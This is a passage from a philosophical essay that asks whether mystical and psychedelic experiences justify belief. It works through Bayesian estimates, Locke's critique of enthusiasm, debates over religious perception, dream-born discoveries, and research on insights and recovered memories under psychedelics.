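- Probability of the report if the claim is true: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305
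- Probability of the report if the claim is false: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

His likelihood ratio is 0.305 ÷ 0.135, or about 2.3, which raises the probability to about 2.2%. If he trusts her more and puts the chance of a false report at 1%, the probability rises to about 2.7%.

The same calculation applies to Paine's chain of retellings. Suppose the husband tells a friend, who tells his sister, and each link is as reliable as the one between wife and husband.

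| Person | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | 3.0 | 2.9% |
| Her husband | 2.3 | 2.2% |
| His friend | 1.9 | 1.9% |
| The friend's sister | 1.6 | 1.6% |

Paine was right that a revelation loses force as it is retold, but on these figures most of the force survives the first retelling. Doubt about the woman's honesty and accuracy explains only the small gap between her 2.9% and her husband's 2.2%. It can't explain why she should be certain while he is unmoved, and with a probability still below 3%, she has no grounds for certainty herself. If he had started with a much lower probability than hers, he would have finished with a lower one too, but that disagreement would have existed before the revelation.

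A stranger who reads her story in a magazine has much weaker evidence than her husband does. Suppose 50 people attended the retreat and the editor wanted one striking account. If each person independently has a 10% chance of such an experience when the claim is false, the chance that at least one of them will have it is about 99.5%. If the claim is true, the chance is practically 100%. The editor would have found a story either way, so the reader's likelihood ratio is about 1.005, even if every word of the article is accurate. The husband would have heard about his wife's week whatever happened, so her report can change his belief nearly as much as the experience changes hers. James noticed a similar selection in religious history, where schools of mysticism had preserved the examples that fitted them best.

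### Evidence that words do not carry

The calculation assumed that the husband knows what sort of experience his wife had. If her words leave out something important, the gap between them could be much larger.

In *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996), the American philosopher Peter van Inwagen suggested that some evidence can't be communicated to others. He believed that people could not have free will if the past and the laws of nature settled everything they did. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed, although he was formidably intelligent and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had an insight Lewis lacked. He thought it must be "incommunicable", because he had done all he could to communicate it and Lewis still disagreed. He added that this guess might be wrong. He was confident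 only that something must justify people in holding philosophical beliefs that their equals reject.

He meant an insight that would still be inaccessible to others after the person who had it had described everything she could. It differs from ordinary private evidence, such as memories and sensations, which a person can't hand to a court but can usually describe.

Van Inwagen used the idea against critics who demand more evidence for religious beliefs than for political or philosophical ones. He argued that if only public evidence counts, such as photographs, meter readings and published arguments, then most political and philosophical beliefs also lack sufficient evidence, since informed people would otherwise agree about them far more than they do. If insight that people can't communicate also counts, nobody can be confident that every religious believer lacks it. He did not argue that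 any religious belief is justified.

*Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the Overcoming Bias site, reconstructs an argument on his behalf. The argument is that philosophers disagree, that nothing they can tell one another adequately explains why, and that some of their grounds must therefore be impossible to communicate. The second step is doubtful, because two people who start from very different probabilities can hear all the same evidence, weigh it the same way and still disagree, without either having a hidden insight.

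Even so, evidence that can't be communicated could make a large difference. Suppose the words "everything was consciousness" fit two kinds of experience, one clear and one murky, and nobody can describe how they differ. If the woman's claim is true, 20 people in 100 have the clear kind and 10 have the murky kind. If it is false, one has the clear kind and nine have the murky kind. The totals are still 30 and 10, so her husband, who can't tell from her words which kind she had, still gives her claim a probability of 2.2%. If she had the clear kind, her likelihood ratio is 20, and the probability of her claim rises to about 17%. If she had the murky kind, her ratio is only about 1.1, and she has less reason to believe her claim than her husband does.

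She can benefit from the hidden difference only if she knows which kind of experience she had and that the clear kind is rare when the claim is false. Nobody has measured how often either kind occurs.

An indescribable experience can also support a claim that the person can share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mystical ineffability to an everyday case in which nobody can explain the taste of coffee to someone who has never drunk it. A coffee drinker can still tell that person which of two cups contains coffee, and if she has been right before, the listener has good reason to believe her. The woman could likewise tell her husband that her experience was the clear kind. If he thought she was good at telling the two kinds apart, he would change his belief nearly as much as she changes hers. If he doubts that she can tell, she should ask herself how she knows which kind she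 had.

Van Inwagen's own example raises the same worry, because Lewis could also have claimed an incommunicable insight. At least one of them would then have been wrong about having it, and presumably it would have felt much the same to both. *Peerage* (2009), by the American philosopher Earl Conee, considers what experts might cite to support their own side in a standing dispute, including a "summary impression of truth", and argues that none of it justifies their position. Van Inwagen later came close to conceding the point. Feldman and Warfield report in their introduction to *Disagreement* (2010) that he couldn't give up his disputed beliefs or accept that they were irrational, but also couldn't satisfactorily answer the arguments for suspending judgment.

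The same volume contains another explanation of why the woman might trust her insight more than her husband does, and it does not require hidden evidence. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood argues that it is rational to have a "fundamental trust" in one's own moral intuitions, and that nobody can have the same sort of trust in another person's. Two people who disagree can therefore each be rationally more confident in their own view. Wedgwood was writing about morality, and extending this to the nature of the universe would take a further argument. If it does extend that far, the woman may rationally be more confident than her husband even if he knows everything she knows. The same applies to the man on the next cushion, who went home equally sure that a personal God made the universe and that it is quite distinct from him.

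### The next morning

By breakfast the woman, too, is relying on a report, her own memory of what happened. James observed that after a mystical state fades, people can often recall its quality only imperfectly, though they keep some memory of its content and a deep sense of its importance. His footnotes include more extreme cases. A woman who took ether for an operation wrote that she had "understood for a moment things that I have now forgotten". Benjamin Paul Blood, an American who published pamphlets about his revelations under anaesthetics, said that people remember such revelations only partially and fitfully. Yet after 27 years of these experiences, he declared that he knew the meaning of existence.

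If the woman's memory is as reliable as her husband took her word to be, her likelihood ratio falls to 2.3, the same as his. Her memory of a remarkable evening is probably more reliable than that. But the parts she couldn't put into words are especially likely to fade, because she couldn't write them down or discuss them with anyone.

She could reply that people often keep a conclusion after losing the evidence for it. A man on a train can rely on his memory of checking that the gas was off, even if he has forgotten what the knob looked like, as long as he was in a fit state to check it. Similarly, she would have to trust that during those twenty minutes she was a good judge of what her experience showed. She can also tell her husband the conclusion she has kept, because it is an English sentence.

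Having the experience again could reassure the woman that she had remembered the first one correctly. James said that people recognise a mystical state when it returns, and Blood found his revelation the same every time. But the woman might have made the same mistake both times.

James also quoted the English writer John Addington Symonds, who was given chloroform for surgery and felt God streaming in on him like light. As the drug wore off, Symonds leapt up shrieking that it was too horrible, and asked the surgeons why they had not killed him. He thought the experience had been a trick of his abnormally excited brain, not a revelation. Later he wondered whether he might have felt the certainty of God that some saints describe.

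## The view that conviction counts for nothing without an outside check

Symonds was sure he had met God, and a little later he was sure his brain had tricked him. He could hardly decide between the two by asking which he had felt more strongly. The English philosopher John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that the strength of a conviction is no evidence that it is true. A person who claims a revelation therefore needs an outside check, meaning a test whose result does not depend on how convinced the person is.

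Locke makes this argument in "Of Enthusiasm", a chapter he added to the fourth edition in 1700. Enthusiasm then meant a mistaken confidence that one was directly inspired by God. Boespflug and Pasnau explain in *Locke on Enthusiasm* that English writers used the word above all for the Quakers, a Protestant movement whose members relied on an inner light from God. Quakers refused to swear oaths or take off their hats as a mark of respect, and some early Quakers had fits when they felt inspired.

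### Locke's circle

Suppose a Quaker weaver becomes certain that the world will end next spring and that God has told him so. Locke would ask whether he perceives that the world will end or that God put the thought into his mind, since he could perceive either without the other. A student, for example, can see that a theorem of Euclid's is true although nobody revealed it to her. A thought may also be one that ordinary thinking can't have produced and still not come from God. Locke suggested that some other spirit might have sent it, which many of his readers would have thought a real danger.

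If the end of the world is self-evident or the weaver can prove it is coming, he doesn't need a revelation, and his neighbours could learn of it the same way. If he believes it because God said so, he has an excellent reason, since Locke agreed that God can neither lie nor be mistaken. But then he has to know that God said so. The weaver answers that the light in his mind is too bright to resist. Locke replied that this metaphor means only that he is very sure. The weaver's reasoning is therefore circular, since he believes the message because it is a revelation, and believes it is a revelation because he is sure of it.

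Locke denied that a believer could escape from the circle by being very sure, because sureness is not a sign of being right. He wrote that "crooked things may be as stiff and inflexible as straight". Zealots of opposite parties are equally sure of themselves, and if their sureness proved that God had inspired them, God would be contradicting himself. St Paul was sure he was doing right when he persecuted the Christians.

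Disagreement among zealots falls slightly short of proving Locke's claim that conviction is worthless as evidence. Suppose four sects hold incompatible doctrines, one of which is true, and that of every 100 firm believers, 40 are convinced of the true doctrine and 20 of each false one. Most of them are wrong, but a believer picked at random is still twice as likely to be convinced of a given doctrine if it is true, so his conviction raises its probability from 25% to 40%. Juries likewise learn something from witnesses who contradict one another. Locke would have to know that true doctrines convince no more people than false ones, and his opponents would have to know that they convince more. Neither side can find out by counting believers, because they first need some other way to tell which doctrine is true.

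Locke thought that people who love truth never hold a claim more firmly than their proofs support, so any extra certainty must come from something else, such as laziness, vanity or the glory of being inspired. He added that people who impose on their own minds are soon ready to impose on other people's. Lucci (2024), in *Locke on Religious Enthusiasm as a Form of Madness*, argues that Locke regarded enthusiasm as a sort of madness, in which a person joins ideas that have no real connection.

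The woman at the retreat doesn't say that anyone sent her a message, but Locke's first question still applies to her. She may have perceived that the universe is made of consciousness, or she may have had an astonishing twenty minutes that left her sure of it. If she perceived it, she should be able to name something she perceived that would have been different in a universe made of matter.

### What Locke would accept

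Locke thought that reason has to examine whether a revelation came from God, but does not have to prove what it says. After that examination, a person may believe things that reason could never have discovered. He pointed out that the prophets had wanted more than a feeling. Moses heard a voice from a burning bush and still would not go to Pharaoh until God had turned his rod into a serpent. Gideon asked for a sign although an angel had brought him his orders.

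Locke hardly expected miracles in his own day, so he needed a rule for people who felt inspired by God but had no miracle to prove it. He held that they could safely accept an inspiration if it agreed with reason or scripture.

Scripture is a problematic check because it consists of earlier revelations. Locke called it "attested" because he believed miracles had accompanied it, but his readers had only written reports of those miracles. Scripture is an outside check if the reports are historically reliable; otherwise, Locke was using one group's convictions to certify another's. A Muslim applying the same rule with the Quran would approve different inspirations.

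Locke admitted that agreement with scripture also doesn't show that God sent the message. He said only that believers run no risk in accepting it, since scripture already supports it. A woman who has read in scripture that she should feed the poor, and then feels inspired to do so, has learned nothing new from the inspiration. Under Locke's rule, then, a private revelation without a miracle can't add anything to what reason and scripture already teach.

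The Quakers once tried to meet the stricter standard. According to Boespflug and Pasnau, they compiled a book documenting the miracles that attended their early preaching, but later suppressed it because they wanted to look more respectable.

### The Quaker reply

Robert Barclay, the Quakers' leading theologian, wrote in 1678 that inward revelations never contradict scripture or sound reason, but that they should not be tested against either. He argued that a revelation needs no outside check because it is clear in itself and compels the mind to agree, just as we cannot help agreeing that a contradiction is false.

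Boespflug and Pasnau think that this is not at all absurd, and that it exposes a difficulty for Locke. He believed that a proof consists of small steps, each of which we simply see to be correct. To explain why we should trust this seeing, he wrote that such knowledge forces itself on the mind "like bright sunshine". Barclay had said much the same about the inner light. Locke described a similar experience of his own in the spring of 1695, the same year he decided to write against the enthusiasts. He wrote that, after a winter reading the New Testament, its teaching appeared to him clearer than the noonday sun, and that no sincere reader could doubt what the Christian faith is.

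As Boespflug and Pasnau reconstruct him, Locke answers that a person must not only find a belief irresistible but also perceive how the ideas in it are connected. Anyone who understands "three" and "two" can see that three is more. Nobody can find a connection between next spring and the end of the world by inspecting the two ideas, so the weaver can't be seeing that his belief is true, however compelled he feels. But if someone asks why we should trust our perception of these connections, Locke can only say that we can't help it. Every theory of knowledge may reach a point where it has no further reasons to give, and the enthusiast differs mainly in reaching that point immediately.

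The inner light is still not as good as arithmetic, because we can check arithmetic independently. A man who doubts that 17 times 23 is 391 can lay out pebbles in rows and count them, or ask a stranger who has never met his teacher. Two people whose inner lights conflict have no such check. The Cambridge clergyman John Smith, whom Locke took to be an enthusiast, thought that only people who had defiled their souls with vice could fail to see what was so clear to the good, but each side in a dispute can say that about the other.

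The philosopher Anne Conway, who became a Quaker late in life, saw the problem in 1675: learned people disagreed about which inspirations were real. She prayed that God would give everyone a clear sense of which ones were, but she would then have needed some way to tell whether God had answered.

### Other observers, predictions and causes

Twentieth-century critics asked how people check what they see, without appealing to spirits or scripture. The philosopher C. B. Martin compared "I see a piece of paper" with "I seem to see a piece of paper". If everyone else sees a bare desk and a hand laid on the spot touches only wood, the speaker has to withdraw the first statement but can keep the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martin concluded in 1955 that claims to have experienced God are very close to the second kind of statement.

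Other philosophers described the checks that are missing. Evan Fales argued that people trust their senses partly because they can find several effects of one cause and trace how it produced them. For example, a family that saw a flash and heard a bang can go out and find the scorched tree. William Rowe saw a problem with saying that God can choose whom to meet, a reply Kwan later made. Rowe argued that if other people's failure to perceive God never counts against a person's experience of God, believers can't tell when such an experience is a delusion, and so can't confirm that one is genuine either.

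Alston accepted most of these facts. Gale (1994), in *Why Alston's Mystical Doxastic Practice Is Subjective*, quotes him as saying that we know nothing about the mechanism by which God would appear to people and can find no useful regularities in when he does. Alston also conceded that the Christian practice is inferior to sense perception as a source of knowledge. But he thought it was good enough because Christians have their own tests, and he called it epistemic imperialism to impose one practice's tests on all others. He argued that since God is a free and supernatural being, we shouldn't expect to be able to check on him as we check on a piece of paper.

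Gale replied that explaining why an experience fails a test does not help it pass. If a motorist's dashboard camera was broken on the day of an accident, that explains why there is no film, but it is not evidence of what happened. He added that the great religions all have tests like the Christian ones, and that incompatible beliefs pass these tests because each religion decides for itself what counts as spiritual growth.

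Gale also argued, more ambitiously, that experiences of God aren't perceptions at all. Two people on opposite pavements can work out from where they are standing that they see the same parked car. But if God has no position in space or time, two mystics have no way to tell whether they met one being or two similar ones. Alston counted any state in which something seems to present itself to a person as a perception, but Gale objected that this would include pains and after-images.

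According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerome Gellman defends the mystics on this point. People identify physical objects by considering their qualities and positions together, within a shared practice of identifying such objects. He sees no reason why identifying God could not belong to a different practice with its own criteria. The encyclopedia adds that our beliefs about physical objects have far more support than they need, so a belief with much less might still have enough.

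Gellman seems to be partly right. The number 17 has no position in space either, yet mathematicians in Lima and Lagos know that they are talking about the same number, and they catch each other's mistakes about it. So an outside check doesn't have to resemble feeling a desk for paper, and Gale asks for too much if he insists that it should. But mathematicians have a check that can reveal their mistakes, since someone who redoes a wrong sum tends to get a different answer. An experience that fits the Christian tradition would fit it equally well if the tradition were false. Comparing experiences with the tradition can rule out those that conflict with it, but it can't show whether the tradition is right.

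Broad compared people who have no religious experience to tone-deaf people, according to lecture notes on his 1930 argument. The comparison is a fair warning that failing to perceive something doesn't prove there is nothing to perceive. But a tone-deaf person can still test whether musicians hear something by putting two of them in separate rooms, playing both the same unfamiliar tune and comparing what they write down.

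### Heaven, snakes and the brain

The social reformer Beatrice Webb once told the British philosopher Bertrand Russell that fasting gave her exquisite visions. He agreed that people who eat too little see visions, and added that people who drink too much see snakes. According to his autobiography, she thought this inexcusably flippant. He later turned the remark into an argument in his 1935 book *Religion and Science*, writing that science can make no distinction between a man who "eats little and sees heaven" and one who "drinks much and sees snakes". He reasoned that both have abnormal perceptions because both are in an abnormal physical condition.

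Finding the cause of an experience in the brain doesn't discredit it, though people often take this argument to mean that it does. Brain activity also accompanies doing a sum correctly or seeing a bus that is really there. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees and one that works both have complete physical explanations, but the stuck one is useless because it would read 20 degrees even in a snowstorm. Likewise, what matters about the fasting man is whether fasting would have made him see heaven even if there were no heaven to see.

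Russell argued that normal perceptions must correspond to the facts to some extent because they have to be useful in the struggle for life, and that we have no such reason to trust abnormal ones. The argument works well for perceptions of snakes, since ancestors who often saw snakes that weren't there, or missed ones that were, would have done badly. It works less well for beliefs about the nature of reality. Our ancestors didn't survive by being right about whether matter or mind is fundamental, so the argument gives materialists no better reason to trust their ordinary intuitions on that question than it gives mystics to trust their visions.

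Russell's joke also leaves out how we know that the drunkard is wrong, which is mainly that other people have looked and found no snakes. Nobody has checked the fasting man's heaven in this way. Fasting might still be a reason to doubt him if fasting people often make mistakes about things that others can check, but somebody would have to show that they do.

Broad took the opposite view to Russell's. He wrote that a person might need to be slightly "cracked" to have peepholes into a world beyond the senses. Abnormal eyes can have a somewhat similar effect. The lens of the eye blocks most ultraviolet light, and some people who have lost a lens to surgery can see ultraviolet as a pale blue. We know they perceive something real because an experimenter can switch an ultraviolet lamp on and off and ask them when it is lit. Broad is right that an abnormal brain could let a person perceive more,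 but most abnormalities don't, so even someone who does perceive more needs a test like the one with the lamp to show it.

W. T. Stace argued, in his principle of causal indifference, that if two experiences feel exactly alike, we can't call one a genuine mystical experience and deny the name to the other merely because a drug caused it. This is a sensible rule for using the word "mystical", but it doesn't show that the two experiences are equally good evidence. A man who sees an oak and a man who hallucinates one may have experiences that feel exactly alike, but only the first has found an oak. The principle can even count against a monk who believes he has experienced God. If his experience feels just like one that a drug produces whether or not God exists, he can't tell from the feeling which kind he has had.

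Critics still have to name a cause that fits the cases, and some popular explanations, such as temporal lobe epilepsy, don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these seizures cause ecstatic experiences in only 1 to 2% of patients and more often bring fear and anxiety. One study of medieval Christian mystics and ascetics found no evidence of major mental illnesses such as schizophrenia.

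The teacher's evening talks are a more likely cause of the woman's belief. A retreat centre could test this by giving half its guests talks about atoms instead. If 30% of those who heard about consciousness and 2% of the others went home believing that the universe is made of it, the talks would have produced most of those beliefs. That alone would not discredit the beliefs, since most people believe in electrons because of physics lectures. But physics lecturers' claims rest on experiments that would have come out differently if there were no electrons. The woman would have to ask whether her teacher's belief similarly depends on what the universe is made of.

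### Dreams that led to discoveries

Some insights that came in odd ways have turned out to be right. Otto Loewi, a German-born pharmacologist in Graz, suspected that nerves act on the heart by releasing a chemical, but for years he couldn't think of a way to test this. One night around Easter, in 1920 or 1921, he woke, scribbled down an idea and went back to sleep. In the morning he couldn't read his own writing. The next night the idea came back at three o'clock, and he got up and went straight to the laboratory.

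Loewi kept two frog hearts beating in salt solution. He stimulated the nerve that slows the first heart, then moved some of the fluid around it to the second. The second heart slowed too, although he had not stimulated its nerve. If nerves worked by electricity alone, the fluid should have made no difference. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 1936. He later said that if he had considered the idea by day he would have rejected it, because it seemed unlikely that enough of the chemical would leak into the fluid.

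The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who had little formal training, credited his formulas to the goddess Namagiri and said that some had come to him in dreams. In 1913 he sent many results to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. Hardy knew some of them already, proved others with effort, and thought that a few must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. Mathematicians have since confirmed nearly all of the thousands of results in Ramanujan's notebooks. But he also told Hardy about a formula for counting the prime numbers below any given number, and wrongly claimed that its error would generally stay tiny however large the number grew.

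Philosophers of science distinguish how a person comes to have an idea from what makes it reasonable to accept. Hans Reichenbach named these the context of discovery and the context of justification in 1938. Loewi's dream belongs to the context of discovery, and the response of the second frog's heart belongs to the context of justification. The experiment would have been just as convincing if he had thought of it while awake. So a strange origin is no reason to reject an idea that has passed a good test, but it can't replace the test. Loewi's story is also famous partly because the experiment worked, and nobody has counted the scientists who got up in the night to test ideas that failed.

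The two contexts can affect each other. Once Hardy had confirmed dozens of Ramanujan's formulas, he had good reason to expect the next one to be right, even before anyone had proved it. A record of confirmed results can justify trust in a source of ideas, whether that source is a goddess or an unusual brain. The trust extends only to similar claims, and even then it can be misplaced, as the prime formula shows. If old letters and a long talk with her brother show that the woman was right about the shame, she may take her next sudden thought about her family more seriously, but she would still have no record of being right about the nature of the universe.

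### The request for a result

Readers of LessWrong, a website for people who want to reason better, argued at length about this in January 2018. The argument began when Valentine (2018) announced in *Kenshō* that he had experienced enlightenment the previous September. Kenshō is a Zen term for a moment of understanding that falls short of full attainment. He wrote that he had fallen over laughing because what he saw was so obvious, and that he had mostly failed to explain it to anyone since.

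He blamed this failure on the kind of thing he was trying to explain. He asked readers to imagine people who have forgotten how to look up from their phones. One of them looks up and excitedly texts a friend, Alex, to do the same. Alex replies with a photo of his phone, then types that he is looking up, then says there is nothing above the text except the menu. He takes every instruction to be about something on the screen. Valentine thought his listeners were misunderstanding him in the same way. When he said that everything was "okay", he meant it more as an instruction than a statement, but they heard a theory that nothing matters.

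One reader said he had become very sceptical because so many people had offered him enlightenment. He would find it interesting evidence if someone produced useful insights on unrelated subjects and only afterwards credited them to enlightenment. He added that people sometimes find something hard to explain because they are confused. Another reader compared Valentine to a baker who announces a marvellous cake made by a new technique but will discuss only the technique.

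Valentine said he wasn't urging anyone to seek enlightenment. The request reminded him of asking someone who understands mathematical proof to justify it to people who don't. That person might perform a clever trick, but the others would call him a sorcerer and understand proof no better. A defender added that the cake was a bad comparison, because everyone can recognise a cake but a person may need new concepts to recognise enlightenment.

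That defence is reasonable but incomplete. A listener who doesn't understand a claim hasn't shown that it is false, and the readers had no way to know that Valentine was merely confused. But they had asked for a reason to believe him, and even in the comparison with proof, people can have a reason to believe a result without following the proof. If a mathematician tells a child that the first hundred odd numbers add up to 10,000, the child can check by adding them.

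Valentine then offered some results. He said he could cut through confusion far more easily, had noticed hidden motives of his own, and had repaired his friendship with a former partner he had treated badly. He was rewriting course material for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and said he had correctly predicted which participants it would affect most. He also said he could work well for more than 36 hours at a stretch when he needed to.

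Critics complained that these reports were vague and all came from Valentine. Both complaints are fair, but several of the claims are easy to check. The former partner could give a separate account. Valentine could write down his next prediction about the workshops in advance, and somebody could give him reaction-time tests in the thirtieth hour. Good results would show that something had changed in him, but they would be much weaker evidence for his other claim, that everyone is already enlightened.

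His own parable contains the kind of evidence his readers wanted. A friend who can look up from the phone can see the lamp post Alex is about to walk into and warn him. After the third accurate warning, Alex can tell that his friend has a source of information he lacks, even if he doesn't know what looking up means.

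## The view that such experiences teach about oneself and not about the cosmos

A person can accept Locke's demand for an outside check and still think the woman learned something on her fifth evening. The philosopher Chris Letheby takes roughly this view of psychedelics. Many users say that the drugs reveal a transcendent reality. Many sceptics reply that no such reality exists, so the drugs can only cause compelling hallucinations. In *The Varieties of Psychedelic Epistemology*, Letheby (2019) argues that people may gain real knowledge from psychedelics even if there is no transcendent reality.

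These sceptics accept naturalism, the view that the natural world is all there is. Letheby uses the word strictly, for views on which minds always arise from things without minds, such as atoms. If naturalism in this sense is true, the universe isn't made of consciousness, so the woman's last claim is false, but her other three claims could still be true.

Some critics think they can rule out knowledge from psychedelics in advance. One argues that the drugs impair the brain's ability to represent the world accurately, so they are unlikely to teach anybody anything. Letheby answers that a telescope makes nearby things harder to see but distant things easier to see. Others argue that people shouldn't trust insights they can't check and don't need a drug to learn what they can. Letheby replies that researchers might check the method instead of each insight. If they could show that psychedelics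 generally make people more accurate about their hidden motives, it would be reasonable to trust the next such insight, much as Hardy came to trust Ramanujan's formulas. The critics also overlook that people, like Loewi, have to think of an idea before they can check it.

### What there is to learn

Letheby first considers facts about one's own mind. He takes an example from Benny Shanon, a cognitive scientist who has written about ayahuasca, a psychedelic drink from the Amazon. One drinker saw episodes from her life grouped by theme instead of by date, and noticed what they had in common. Letheby finds it plausible that people learn this way. But people also see patterns that aren't there, and he admits that an imagined pattern might help them just as much. In his later work he borrows the term "placebo insight" for an insight that feels true and helps but is wrong.

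A second kind is knowledge by acquaintance, which comes from meeting something rather than hearing about it. Letheby compares reading about Donald Trump with being in a room with him. The writer Aldous Huxley had studied mysticism for years before he took mescaline, and he still found the experience very different from studying it. Letheby thinks people can become acquainted in this way with how strange and varied experience can be, and can also discover that the ordinary sense of being a separate, lasting self is something the mind constructs and can lose.

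This comes close to the woman's third claim, that nobody has a lasting self. Letheby believes that the self is an illusion, but he doesn't think that losing the sense of it proves this. He points out that people on psychedelics also feel their bodies dissolve, though their bodies still exist. On his view, the woman has learned only that her sense of self can disappear for a while.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger disputes even the smaller claim, because he finds it incoherent to report a selfless state from one's own autobiographical memory. In *Psychedelics*, a later survey of these debates, Letheby gives Raphaël Millière's answer that the woman must have been present to remember the episode but need not have had any sense of herself at the time.

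Letheby also suggests that people can learn a skill. Experienced ayahuasca drinkers keep more control over their thinking under the drug than occasional drinkers do, and he wonders whether they have learned to let frightening thoughts come and go, as meditators try to.

Letheby is most confident about old knowledge that a person comes to feel in a new way. One morning in a forest hut, Shanon noticed how the leaves turned towards the sun and felt that he was seeing the light feed them. He doubted that he had gained any new information. Letheby compares this to a recruit who believes that people will shoot at him and then stands on a battlefield as bullets fly past. The philosopher Sascha Fink objects that a person can come to feel a falsehood in the same way, and then they haven't gained knowledge of any kind. The recruit knows about the bullets because they are real. If the woman had read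 about idealism before the retreat and then felt its truth on the cushion, she would have understood better what idealists mean, but she would have known that idealism is true only if it is in fact true.

The last kind of benefit comes later. Letheby argues that people whose depression, anxiety or addiction eases will also tend to learn and judge better. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) mentions depressed patients who predicted events in their own lives more accurately after psilocybin treatment, because they had become less pessimistic. A patient could benefit this way even if everything she seemed to learn during the session was false.

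### Why the self might be different

A critic may ask why anyone should trust psychedelic insights about their own motives if they don't trust those about the universe. Letheby's answer relies partly on the theory that gives the REBUS paper its name, "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". Carhart-Harris and Friston propose that the brain interprets incoming signals in light of its expectations, and that psychedelics weaken the most general ones, including beliefs about what sort of person one is. Signals that those expectations would have suppressed can then get through. For example, a man who is sure that nobody likes him might finally notice that his colleagues keep inviting him to lunch. Letheby concludes that such insights are probably often accurate, though he insists that people should examine them when sober.

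The philosopher Chiara Caporuscio objects in *Belief Now, True Belief Later* that this reasoning applies equally to the outside world. Most people who look at the hollow back of a mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them, and a popular explanation is that they strongly expect faces to bulge. People on psychedelics see the hollow more accurately. Expectations also keep out silly ideas, so weakening them lets in errors about oneself as well as truths. Letheby replied that psychedelics often distort perception of the outside world, as when walls seem to breathe, but he regards the question as open.

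Caporuscio then offers a different reason to treat the self as special. She imagines a woman, Maria, who comes home from a psychedelic session believing that she deeply wants to be close to people, that a relative she considered greedy acts out of anxiety, and that every moment in time is equally real. Suppose the first two beliefs are false. Maria has kept her distance from people for years and has seldom missed them. But because she now believes she wants company, she opens up to her friends, enjoys it and does it again, and after some months she does want to be close to people. She has much less power over her relative's motives, although her warmth might change them a little, and she has no power over the nature of time.

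Caporuscio thinks beliefs about oneself have an advantage not just because later life offers chances to test them, but because living by them can make them true. She warns that harmful beliefs can come true in the same way. Someone who comes out of a bad session convinced that they can never be happy may stop doing the things that would have made them happy. This is one reason she considers the months after a session so important, when a therapist can help a patient decide which new beliefs to live by.

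### Ringing the brother

The woman's belief that she avoids her brother out of shame is only partly like Maria's, because Maria's was about what she wanted, and she could come to want it. The woman can't change why she has avoided her brother so far. Caporuscio's argument would work better if the woman had said she would like to have her brother back, since she could make that true by ringing him every Sunday until she looked forward to it.

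She can still use the next few months to test the claim about shame. Suppose she owes him money. If she is ashamed of the debt, she should find it easier to ring him once she has repaid it. If she is angry with him about something else, repaying it should make little difference. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will ring within a month of repaying him if shame was the cause, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. If she began by thinking the two equally likely, and she does ring, the probability of shame rises to:

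0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

But her conviction may spoil this test. If she is sure that shame was the obstacle, she may expect to feel free once the money is gone, and ring him for that reason, whatever had kept her from ringing before. If this raises the 20% to 50%, the same phone call brings the probability of shame to only about 55%. When people can make a belief about themselves come true by acting on it, their later behaviour is weaker evidence that it was true to begin with. Evidence from before the retreat, such as an old letter or diary, doesn't have this weakness, because she hadn't yet formed the belief when she wrote it.

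### Memories that come back

Suppose the woman had come home with a memory of her brother locking her in a cellar when she was four. If he never did it, nothing she does now can make it true. She would also be making a claim about him as well as about herself, and he might lose his sister over it.

Carhart-Harris and Friston write that patients on psychedelics quite often report recovering repressed memories, as one did in their own trial of psilocybin for depression. They think it may be most practical to accept such experiences as "psychologically real", meaning that the patient has made an inference that fills a gap in an explanation. They say the same of magical, religious and delusional beliefs. They add that nobody can know the absolute truth, and that people should keep looking for the account with the most evidence, since a flimsy one may later fail them and leave them distressed.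 This is sensible advice about forming beliefs, but calling a memory "psychologically real" doesn't settle whether the event happened, which an accused parent would want to know.

*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* (Timmermann, Watts and Dupuis, 2022) probably describes the same patient. After 25 milligrams of psilocybin, he fought a cruel creature he took to be one of his parents. Then he felt he was a baby whose mother was trying to smother him with a pillow. Two months later, his depression had lifted and the scene hardly troubled him. After six months, the depression was back and he was preoccupied with whether his mother had really done it. He thought something severe must have happened to him, because the scene had "felt more real than the here and now".

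The scene's feeling real is poor evidence that it happened. Adults can remember almost nothing from infancy, so he would be unlikely to remember the pillow even if his mother had used one. The same paper quotes a volunteer who took another psychedelic, DMT, and seemed to learn just as vividly that human beings lie on shelves while machines generate a beautiful world for them. But the relapse doesn't show that the scene was false, or even that worrying about it made him ill again.

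The study team referred him to a specialist therapist for ten more sessions. He came to think that he should ask what the message meant rather than whether the event had happened. Timmermann and colleagues recommend this kind of "gentle touch", in which the therapist neither confirms nor dismisses a memory. They remind therapists that earlier treatments for recovering memories left some patients with false ones. They fear that psychedelics could make this more likely, because the drugs make people more suggestible and more certain.

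When patient and therapist can't establish the facts, the paper suggests asking what would be helpful instead of what is true. The patient revisits the scene and lets the emotion come, then considers what it shows about his values. He might write his mother a letter that he doesn't send. If he still wants an answer and has nobody to ask, he can listen to one piece of music while supposing that the event happened and another while supposing that it was symbolic, and notice which feels truer. The paper says this exercise can't show which is true. It may also be risky, since going over a scene while supposing it to be real seems likely to make him surer that it was. The approach suits a therapist who can't find out what happened. It can help the son make peace with the scene, but it doesn't settle whether his mother actually held the pillow.

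A larger study, Diehl, Calder and Hasler's *The helioscope effect* (2025), surveyed people about difficult memories that came up while they were taking psychedelics or MDMA (ecstasy). A helioscope is an instrument for looking at the Sun safely, and the researchers think these drugs can let people look at painful memories in a similar way. They recruited partly through online forums about psychedelics, and asked anyone who had taken the drugs several times in the past year to choose the session in which memories had been most prominent. They began with 1,333 responses and kept 468, after excluding unfinished surveys, people who failed attention checks, 197 responses that seemed to come from bots and 16 with too many gaps.

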